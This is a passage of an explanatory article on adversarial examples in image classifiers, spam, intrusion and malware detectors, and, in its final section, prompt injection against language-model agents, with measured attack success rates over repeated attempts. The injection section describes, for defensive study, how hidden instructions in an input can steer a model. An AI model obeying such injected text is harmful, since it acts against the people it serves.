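With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors once training was well advanced. With exactly 100, the average distance settled at about 0.7. (A failed search doesn't prove that there are no errors to find.)

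### Why errors are close to almost every point

On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 for n = 500. If we call one direction north, the height of a random point above the equator roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.045. The cap around the north pole that contains 1% of the sphere therefore starts at a height of 0.104, even though the pole is at 1. On an ordinary globe, with n = 3, a 1% cap starts at 0.98.

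Now suppose the network's errors fill that cap. Most points are near the equator, so they only have to move about 0.10 to reach an error. No other arrangement of the errors would put them further away on average. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977 that, among all regions covering a given share of a sphere, a cap has the largest average distance from a random point. This gives the theorem:

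average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n.

Here Φ⁻¹(a) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a share a of a normal distribution falls below. The result is approximate because it uses a normal approximation, which Gilmer and colleagues checked by sampling a million points.

| Error rate | Φ⁻¹(accuracy) | Largest possible average distance for n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
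| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 0.27 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only doubles the distance to the nearest error. The limit on this distance applies to every model, because the proof uses only one fact about the model, the share of the sphere it gets wrong.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to this limit, both for a simple network and for one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. The first network did slightly worse, with a measured distance of 0.18 against a limit of 0.22 for an error rate of three in ten million. The errors were about as far away as the error rates allowed, so on this problem the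 main way to push them further away is to make far fewer of them.

### A perfect network and an almost perfect one

The theorem does not apply to a network with no errors at all, and Gilmer and colleagues managed to train one. Their quadratic network calculates

score = α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where the z values are the input's coordinates after a rotation. A positive score means "outer sphere". The network is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. To see why, take the point on the inner sphere that lies exactly along the first direction. Its score is α₁ − 1, which is wrongly positive if α₁ is above 1. The matching point on the outer sphere has a score of 1.69α₁ − 1, which is wrongly negative if α₁ is below 0.59.

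With an unlimited supply of new training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the right range. With only a million training points, the network again made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. (The paper gives the number as 325 in one place and 394 in another, and puts the error rate at either 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻¹¹.)

A network with bad coefficients can be this accurate because a random point is spread over all 500 directions, so its score depends mostly on the average coefficient. Suppose 250 coefficients are 0.5 and the other 250 are 1.1. Each is outside the range, but their average is 0.8. Typical scores are then −0.2 on the inner sphere and 0.35 on the outer sphere, and the network misclassifies fewer than one random point in 10¹⁸. Yet a typical point on the inner sphere reaches an error if it moves 0.36 towards the directions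 with a coefficient of 1.1. By a similar calculation, Gilmer and colleagues estimate that a model in 2,000 dimensions could ignore 62% of them and still make only one mistake in 10¹⁴.

Further training can even introduce errors into a network that had none. When the quadratic network started with all its coefficients in the right range and was trained on the limited data, its average loss on test points fell, but after 1,000 steps the search found errors again. Training reduces the average loss, which can fall when the network assigns a higher probability to the correct label on typical points but starts to misclassify a few unusual ones.

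### Errors in noisy pictures

Noisy copies of a photograph are spread almost evenly over a sphere, though photographs themselves are not. If we add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each of a picture's n values, nearly every copy ends up about σ√n from the original, in a random direction. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to connect errors on noisy pictures with adversarial examples.

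A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of these copies wrong and the boundary between its verdicts is flat, as it is for a linear model. The distance from the original picture to the nearest error is then

σ × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23,

which is about 24 times closer than the noisy copies. Random noise has a length of 5.54, but it usually moves the picture only about 0.1 in the direction of the boundary. An attacker can put the whole change into that direction.

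For a curved boundary, a theorem similar to the one for spheres applies to the noisy copies. If any model gets at least 1% of them wrong, then at least half of them lie within 0.23 of an error. The original picture may be farther than 0.23 from an error.

Ford and colleagues searched for errors near the original test pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using several networks, and most of the distances they measured were close to what a flat boundary predicts. But the prediction can be far off for a single picture. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189, but when it accepted any wrong answer, it found an error at only 0.024.

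Training on noisy pictures reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them. A network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly, but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same amount of noise. An ordinary network scores about 95% on new pictures without noise.

### From spheres to real pictures

The theorem about spheres depends on the points being spread equally in all directions. Gilmer and colleagues used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, to test whether anything similar holds for real pictures. Each MNIST picture has 784 values, but the pictures vary mostly along about 100 directions. The researchers drew a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, so that 1% of the digits fell on the far side. If a model made errors everywhere beyond that boundary and nowhere else, the average distance from a digit to the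 nearest error would be 6.59.

An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Its error rate alone can't explain this, because a model could make slightly more errors and have them five times further away. Another network, trained to resist attacks, had an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated distance of 5.0. The true distance is probably smaller, since a search can miss the closest errors. Still, its errors were much further away even though it made twice as many mistakes on ordinary digits, whereas on the spheres more mistakes meant closer errors.

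Attacks on pictures also differ from the search on the spheres because they may produce inputs that would never occur naturally. Like the single-word spam filter, a classifier with a true error of zero can still be wrong about such inputs. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every picture, so its value is always 0. A linear classifier's weight for that pixel then has no effect on its training or test error. But if the weight happens to be 100, raising the pixel's value by 0.02 raises the score by 2, which may be enough to change the classification.

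Better accuracy may therefore not be needed to resist attacks on real pictures, and it is not always enough. Gilmer and colleagues found the MNIST result encouraging because it leaves room for networks to resist attacks better at their current error rates.

In theory, one can also build a resistant classifier from an accurate one. In *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, Głuch and Urbanke (2019) divide the space of inputs into small cells and give every input in a cell the label that the accurate classifier gives to most of the data there. If the cells are too small to contain inputs from both classes, the new classifier makes at most twice as many errors as the old one. A small change to an input can alter its label only by moving it into another cell.

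The difficulty is again that in a space with many dimensions, most inputs are close to the edge of their cell. The general guarantee therefore covers only changes much smaller than the gap between the classes. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, and the guarantee covers changes below about 0.0006 at best, although the rule with its boundary at 1.15 withstands any change below 0.15.

### How well trained defences work

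The most successful defence is *adversarial training*. At each training step, the computer first searches for the change that most increases the loss on each picture, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed pictures. In symbols, it minimises the average over the training pictures of

max loss(x + δ, y), over all permitted changes δ.

The permitted changes might be all those that alter each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. A ten-step search multiplies the computation needed for training by about nine.

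*Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly even after an attack has searched for a permitted change that would make the network misclassify the picture. The RobustBench leaderboard measures it with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 186 defended models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each task. These models are all from 2024, the latest year on the leaderboard.

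| Pictures and permitted change | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model on unchanged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of up to 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, each value by up to 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, each value by up to 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

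These robust accuracies are upper limits, because a better attack might find errors that AutoAttack missed. Better attacks have defeated many defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, then broke seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and later broke thirteen more. Some defences have a mathematical guarantee, but it typically covers only changes too small for people to notice. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, says progress has been slow over the past decade even on small changes to inputs.

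Some of the missing accuracy is due to the test itself. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial pictures and reached a robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10. They predict from the trend that larger networks and more data would eventually raise this to about 90%. In a small study, they estimated that people would also agree with the original labels for only about 90% of the attacked pictures. The attack had changed the other 10% so much that the labels no longer fitted. This couldn't happen on the spheres, because the search kept each point on its own sphere.

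A robust accuracy of 75% is still well below 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that larger networks alone will make up the difference. They estimate that matching human accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

In every row of the table, the most robust model is less accurate on unchanged pictures than the best ordinary one. Part of this gap exists because defended models often use older designs. When Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design, those defended against changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate, and those defended against changes of up to 4/255 on ImageNet were 8.5 points less accurate. Only about half of the matches across all the tasks used exactly the same design. In two cases, the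 defended model was about 0.4 points more accurate than its match.

In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and others argued that making a classifier resistant to attack can unavoidably lower its accuracy. For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one strong input equals the label 95% of the time. There are also 1,000 weak inputs, each with an average of 0.1 times the label and independent noise of variance 1. The sum of the weak inputs averages 100 times the label, with a standard deviation of about 32, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every input by 0.2 can change each weak input's average to −0.1 times the label, and the sign of the sum is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong input resists this attack, but it is right only 95% of the time.

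Yao-Yuan Yang and others replied in 2020 that real image datasets are different, because pictures from different classes are further apart than these attacks can move them. A classifier could then be both accurate and robust. Głuch and Urbanke prove more generally that, for two classes with no label noise, the lowest possible error under attacks of size ε equals the smallest share of the data you would have to remove to leave the classes 2ε apart. If the classes are already that far apart, the lowest possible error is zero.

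The two arguments are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. If Yang and others are right about photographs, the loss of accuracy that Bunzel measured comes from how networks learn, including how much data they have, and could in principle disappear. But nobody has yet trained a network that avoids this loss on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at the change sizes in the table.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on inputs changed in ways outside the permitted set. In Ford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy on noisy and blurred pictures but lowered it from 85.7% to 55.3% on pictures with the most severe change in contrast.

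### Overfitting in adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. But in 2020, Leslie Rice and others found that adversarially trained networks overfit, and that stopping early improved their robust accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same pattern for a standard network on CIFAR-10. The network's robust accuracy on test images jumped when the learning rate first fell, after 100 passes through the data, then dropped over the following passes.

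One likely reason is that 50,000 pictures are too few for adversarial training, in which the network has to fit every permitted change to each picture as well as the picture itself. Ludwig Schmidt and others proved in 2018 that learning to resist attacks can require more data than learning to classify unchanged inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million artificial pictures to supply the extra data in their experiments.

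A more sudden failure can occur when developers save time by searching for the worst change in a single step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 12/255. After training with the simplest single-step search, a network classified 80.2% of unchanged pictures correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. A modified single-step search gave 71.1% and 32.1%, so anyone who measured only the ordinary test error would choose the first network. Researchers call the sudden loss of accuracy on attacked pictures "catastrophic overfitting". Unlike the catastrophic exact fits described earlier, it leaves the network still doing well on unchanged pictures.

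### What regularisation can do

Gilmer and colleagues' networks had adversarial examples even though training only minimised the loss, with no penalty on large weights, so limiting how closely a model fits its training data doesn't explain why adversarial examples exist. Limiting a network's size can still cause errors. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units must give at least 1,000 directions a coefficient of zero, so it misclassifies points on the outer sphere that lie along those directions. Its estimated error rate on that sphere was only 10⁻⁹.

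We could instead remove the errors by requiring all the coefficients of the quadratic network to be equal. Training then has only one number to find, and with any value between 0.59 and 1 the network classifies every point on both spheres correctly. We can choose this rule because we know that the spheres look the same in every direction, but nobody knows an equally simple rule for photographs.

Weight decay uses no such knowledge about the problem. For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the boundary is |score| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Halving all the weights and the constant term halves both the score and ‖w‖, so the distance stays the same. Weight decay helps only if it changes the weights relative to one another. For example, it would shrink the useless weight on the black corner pixel to zero, because nothing in the training data pushes that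 weight back up.

*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger result for specially constructed data. One network classifies every training and test example correctly, but for nearly half of them, a tiny change to the example changes the network's output. Another network with the same architecture also makes no mistakes, and no change of that size alters its output. The two networks can have almost identical weights, so minimising the loss, with or without a penalty on large weights, cannot reliably select the second network.

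The unstable network has this problem because about half of the data lie exactly on its boundary. Adversarial training could detect this by testing small movements around each example, but testing all of them becomes impractical when there are many dimensions. Finding the exact distance to a network's nearest error is also computationally hard in general, so researchers usually rely on searches that may miss that error.

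A network can pass every check on its training and test examples and still be unstable on some inputs that have not yet turned up. Bastounis and colleagues construct another kind of data for which this is very likely. The number of examples needed to rule it out by testing grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that photographs or emails behave like them. In the construction, the chance that a random new input is unstable also shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, so unstable inputs would matter mostly if someone were looking for them.

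## Spam filters and intrusion detectors: what changes when an opponent chooses the inputs

On the two spheres, a simple search quickly found errors that 20 million random tests had missed. People who send spam or write malicious software also have good reason to search for errors. But detectors have a problem even before anyone tries to evade them, because hostile inputs are usually rare compared with legitimate ones.

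### One score and one cut-off

An *intrusion detector* watches a computer or network for signs of a break-in. Like the office's spam filter, it typically scores each event and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Where the scores of attacks and legitimate events overlap, the operator can miss fewer attacks only by accepting more false alarms.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tested a spam filter on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. When they treated blocking a legitimate email as 10 times as bad as missing a spam email, the filter blocked 2 legitimate emails and missed 94 spam emails. When they treated it as 1,000 times as bad, the filter blocked 1 and missed 165. The filter blocked emails less readily, but it was no better at telling spam from legitimate email. Improving that would require a better way of scoring emails, for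 example one that also uses the sender's history.

### Twenty hostile records in a million

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that has a couple of dozen users and writes a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records involve an attack.

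Suppose a detector catches 99% of the hostile records and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the honest ones. Each day it raises about 20 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. If h is the share of records that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

hd / (hd + (1 − h)f).

With h = 0.00002, d = 0.99 and f = 0.001, only 1.9% of the detector's alarms are real, even though it classifies 99.9% of records correctly. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% correctly. Ignoring how rare hostile records are is known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

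A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more hostile inputs through. The table below assumes that honest scores are normally distributed around 0 and hostile scores around 5.4, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hostile records caught | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1% | 99.9% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
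| 3.1 | 0.1% | 99% | 1,000 | 20 | 1.9% |
| 3.7 | 0.01% | 96% | 100 | 19 | 16% |
| 4.3 | 0.001% | 88% | 10 | 18 | 64% |
| 4.8 | 0.0001% | 75% | 1 | 15 | 94% |

This detector has to miss about one hostile record in eight for most of its alarms to be true. The false-alarm rate affects the share of true alarms far more than the detection rate does. Axelsson calculates that with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are true if the detector catches every attack, and 58% are still true if it catches only 70% of attacks.

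At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, judging records in groups of ten would reduce false alarms from 1,000 a day to 100. But only two groups would be hostile, so still only about 2% of the alarms would be true. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring such a detector. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to go by, but studies of power station and factory operators suggested that most lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

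He then compared his limit of one false alarm in 100,000 with published tests from the 1990s. Several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than the limit, while a few came close to meeting it. His figure of two attempts a day was a guess, and an installation under constant attack could tolerate a higher false-alarm rate.

### The spam game

A filter's test error is still useful if the mail changes only a little. If no email becomes more than k times as common as it was during testing, the filter's error rate can grow at most k-fold, because each email it gets wrong is at most k times as common. With k = 10, an error rate of one in a million becomes at most one in 100,000. But a spammer who finds one email that gets through can keep sending only that email. It may become a million times as common as before, and the bound then allows an error rate of 100%.

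The guarantees based on the VC dimension fail for the same reason. They apply only to the distribution that supplied the training data, and the spammer's mail no longer comes from it. Unlike the researchers who rebuilt the ImageNet test set, a spammer changes the inputs in response to the model's mistakes, so every new filter can lead to a new distribution of mail.

Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a game between a filter and a sender. Their filter used a method called *naive Bayes*, which gives each word the weight

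ln(how often the word appears in spam / how often it appears in honest mail).

The filter adds up the weights and blocks an email if the total is above a threshold. In the simplest version of the game, the sender can add words to a spam email but not remove any. The sender loses one point for each added word and gains 20 for each spam email that gets through, so adding as many as 20 words is worthwhile. The sender's best plan is to add the words most typical of legitimate email until the total falls below the threshold.

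Once the sender responded, the filter missed all 481 spam emails, up from 94. Its overall error rate rose from 3.3% to 16.7%, slightly higher than that of a filter that lets everything through.

The researchers then changed the filter to account for the sender's disguises. For each incoming email, the new filter identifies the spam emails that the sender could have disguised as this one and adds up their probabilities. An email that only just passes as legitimate and contains several of the sender's favourite words is now suspicious. This filter missed 93 spam emails and blocked no legitimate ones. When the sender could replace words with synonyms, it missed 164 spam emails, compared with 408 for the original filter.

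The recovery depends on strong assumptions. Whoever builds the filter must know the sender's costs and exactly how the sender will use them, and the sender must expect the filter to stay the same. The formula for the new filter also assumes that spammers always disguise an email when doing so would benefit them. Taken literally, it would let the original version of such an email through, so a spammer who added no words could do better than one who did.

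In a longer version of the game, the two sides took turns responding to each other. The words the sender had added became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The sender then switched to other words. The old words became rare in spam, so the next filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

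Dalvi and colleagues proved that a version of the game with very simple costs has a stable pair of strategies, in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Finding the pair requires the exact probability of every possible email, which neither side knows in practice.

### How malware detectors age

Malicious software, or *malware*, changes over time, partly because the people who write it want to avoid detection. Legitimate software changes too. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the combined effect of these changes on two published Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware.

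Their main measure was the *F1 score*. If P is the share of alarms that are true and R is the share of malware that the detector catches, F1 is 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect detector scores 1. In ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following two years, DREBIN scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32.

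Cross-validation gave such high scores because it mixed the three years together. Malware comes in families of related programs, and a random split nearly always puts some members of each family in the training set. A detector tested on an app from 2015 may therefore have trained on a close relative from 2016, whereas a detector in use can't train on apps that don't exist yet. A developer who used cross-validation to choose the strength of a penalty would be tuning it for an easier task than the one the detector has in use.

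The share of malware in the test set also affects a detector's score. Pendlebury and colleagues trained a version of MaMaDroid on data that were 90% malware. It scored 0.30 on a realistic test set with 10% malware, and 0.96 after they removed enough benign apps to make the test set 90% malware. The score rose because the detector had far fewer benign apps to flag by mistake, which is the base-rate effect again. It was no better at catching malware.

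Retraining slows the decline, but somebody has to label the new apps. Each month, the researchers tried labelling only the apps whose classification was least certain. The table gives the average F1 score over the two test years.

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels needed over two years | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
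| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 programs a day. At that rate, labelling every app would take 900 working days, while labelling a tenth of them would take 90 and bring most of the benefit. Even with every app labelled, both detectors stayed well below their cross-validation scores, because each month's new malware arrives before anyone has labelled it. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, again concludes that retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

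The detectors could also set aside apps they could not classify with confidence, for a person to inspect. This raised DREBIN's score to 0.72 without any new labels, but left more than 10,000 apps in quarantine. MaMaDroid's score fell to 0.28.

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) reduced the labelling further in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*. They had experts label a few informative programs and let the detector label those it was confident about. On Android and Windows malware, this matched the results of full labelling with up to 90% less manual work. However, the detector may confidently label new malware as harmless and then train on that mistake.

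Some detectors get worse more slowly than the Android ones. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a standard detector for Windows programs had an F1 score of 0.948 on files from the summer of 2023 and 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. The score of a new method, which compares a program's code with known examples, fell only from 0.968 to 0.951, but this result comes from the researchers who designed the method.

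Over a few months, the effect can be hard to see at all. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, collected 3.2 million files of six types, half of them malicious. They trained a detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12 weeks. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms, it caught 94.5% of the malware, and the researchers concluded that it coped well with small changes over time. (At Axelsson's base rate, 1% false alarms would still mean about 10,000 false alarms a day for 19 true ones.)

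The same detector did worse on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families that were missing from its training data. Its precision–recall score, which summarises how many alarms are true across all thresholds, was 0.90, compared with nearly 1.00 on the full test set. Some of this drop occurred because malware made up less than 1% of the files in this test instead of half.

Clearer evidence comes from 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first. In the main test, the learned detector scored a randomly chosen malicious file lower than a randomly chosen harmless one only 0.3% of the time. For the missed files, this happened 4.6% of the time. This measure does not depend on how rare the malware is. The missed files came from the whole collection period, so their age can't be the main reason for the higher error rate. Some of what made them hard for the antivirus products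 to detect also made them hard for the learned detector.

Companies retrain their spam and malware filters every few months, days or even hours, according to an AI Village essay. They may not know how well the current version works, because reports of missed spam arrive late and depend on users' moods. The essay adds that most attackers rely on simple manual changes to their programs. Mathematically calculated adversarial examples probably exist among real malware, but they take much more effort and are rare.

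### An exact list behind a learned model

A system can include a model that makes mistakes and still catch every item on a known list. A browser, for example, might need to block a million web addresses known to be malicious. The full list takes up a lot of memory, so the browser can use a *Bloom filter*, a compact record of the list that never misses a listed address but sometimes blocks an unlisted one.

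A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store an address, the computer applies several fixed formulas to it, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an address later, it applies the same formulas and blocks the address if every bit they pick is 1. It always blocks a stored address, because no bit ever goes back to 0. It can also block an unlisted address by accident, if other addresses have set all of its bits.

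In 2017, Tim Kraska and others proposed the *learned Bloom filter*, which puts a trained model in front of a backup Bloom filter. The model scores each address, and the browser blocks those above a threshold. For the rest, the browser checks the backup. To build the backup, the designers run the finished model on the whole list and store every address that it misses. The browser therefore blocks every listed address, even if the model alone would miss half.

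Adding the model can save memory. An ordinary Bloom filter with a 1% false-alarm rate needs about 9.6 bits per address, or 1.2 megabytes for a million addresses. Suppose a model catches half the list and wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate addresses. The backup filter then stores the other 500,000 addresses. If its false-alarm rate is also 0.5%, it needs about 11 bits per address, or 0.7 megabytes. The combined false-alarm rate is again about 1%, so the design saves memory if the model takes up less than half a megabyte. The threshold trade-off remains, but an address the model misses now adds a few bits of storage instead of causing a security failure.

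The false alarm rate has no such guarantee. The 0.5% is an estimate from a sample of harmless addresses, and it can be far too low if people visit different addresses or an opponent picks ones that the model wrongly blocks.

The guarantee against misses depends on having the complete list in advance. The designers have every address and know the right answer for each, so they can find and store all the ones the model misses. They can't do this for attacks that nobody has seen yet. If an attacker registers a new address, the guarantee doesn't cover it, and the only defense is the model, which makes errors. Lists of known attack patterns have the same weakness. Axelsson notes that in tests of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, systems based on such patterns caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new.

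## Filters and language models that read hostile text

An office that uses a language model to sort its mail might also let the model answer routine emails, look up customer records and pay invoices. Developers call a language model that can take such actions an *agent*. An attacker who writes to this office no longer has to get a malicious attachment past the filter, because the text of the email may be enough to make the agent do something harmful.

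*Prompt injection* is the placing of text in material that a language model reads, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. If a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, an applicant could include a sentence asking the model for a high score. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter will give the application to the model.

### Why instructions and data share one channel

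Websites have long had a problem that looks similar. Many build a database command, in a language called SQL, around whatever a visitor types into a form. If the site is carelessly written, the database may run part of the visitor's text as a command, a problem known as SQL injection. The remedy is a *parameterised query*, in which the site sends a fixed command with an empty slot and the database treats anything in the slot as data. Like the password check, this works for every possible string.

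A language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the application as one sequence of tokens, with no separate slot for the application, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark where the application begins and ends, and train the model to ignore instructions between the marks. This makes attacks harder, but the model learns the distinction from examples, so it can make mistakes on new text.

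In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, warned developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against treating the two problems as alike. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

David C prefers to compare a language model to a *confused deputy*, a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into misusing. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to plan for attacks that succeed. His argument is based on how current models process text, so it doesn't rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart.

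### One attempt and two hundred attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1%, the formula gives 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Some developers now publish success rates for different numbers of attempts, so we can compare its predictions with measurements.

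Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model operates a computer through its screen. An automated attacker, built by the security company Gray Swan, had up to 200 attempts at each scenario and could refine its text as it went. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one attempt succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios. Extra safeguards, which look for injected instructions and alert the model, lowered these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%. Anthropic notes that the attacker was tuned against Claude and the scenarios were simplified, so success rates in real use would probably be lower.

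Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a later model, reports a different Gray Swan test with 28 scenarios. The attacks came from a public contest, and the testers kept 1,130 that tended to work on several models. Without safeguards, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 5, as did 2.0% of attackers with 15 attempts.

In an older Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gray Swan and Anthropic later corrected grading mistakes in the test, and Anthropic has stopped using it. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the risk, but they still show how the success rate grew with the number of attempts.

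The rows below come from four tests. Readers can compare the last column with the one before it, but not with the results of another test.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
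| Opus 4.6, computer use, safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, computer use, no safeguards | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The formula is too high in every row. For Opus 4.6, 200 attempts achieved about as much as eight independent ones would have.

The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose two tests both have an average success rate of 1% per attempt. In the first, every scenario has a rate of 1%, so a hundred attempts on each break about 63% of them. In the second, a tenth of the scenarios have a rate of 10% and the rest are immune, so a hundred attempts on each break nearly all of the weak scenarios, or about 10% of the total.

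The last row of the table is close to this second case. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all, and about 15 succeeded. If those successes had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one, but all of them were in a single scenario. The average success rate of 0.54% therefore doesn't describe any of the scenarios, because the rate was about 7.5% in that one and zero in the other 13.

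Differences between attackers have a similar effect. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a November 2026 contest that covered prompt injection and other kinds of attack. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 participants had any success, although many of the others may have tried only a few times.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and the formula then gives too low a probability of success. But repeated attempts give the defender more chances to notice the attack. David C recommends watching for failed actions by the model, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

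### Thousands of attacks, few different ones

Automated attack tools tend to produce similar attacks, which is a problem when developers train models on their output. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two published attack tools against the same small language model. The first found 7,132 working attacks and the second found 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

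The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst test, the attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 scenarios, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The gap could partly be luck, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three setups.

They think that much of the larger collection of 7,132 attacks consisted of the same few tricks in different words. A model trained on such a collection can overfit to those wordings and remain open to other attacks.

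The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on a public test succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of 40 scenarios, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks worked in them before the training.

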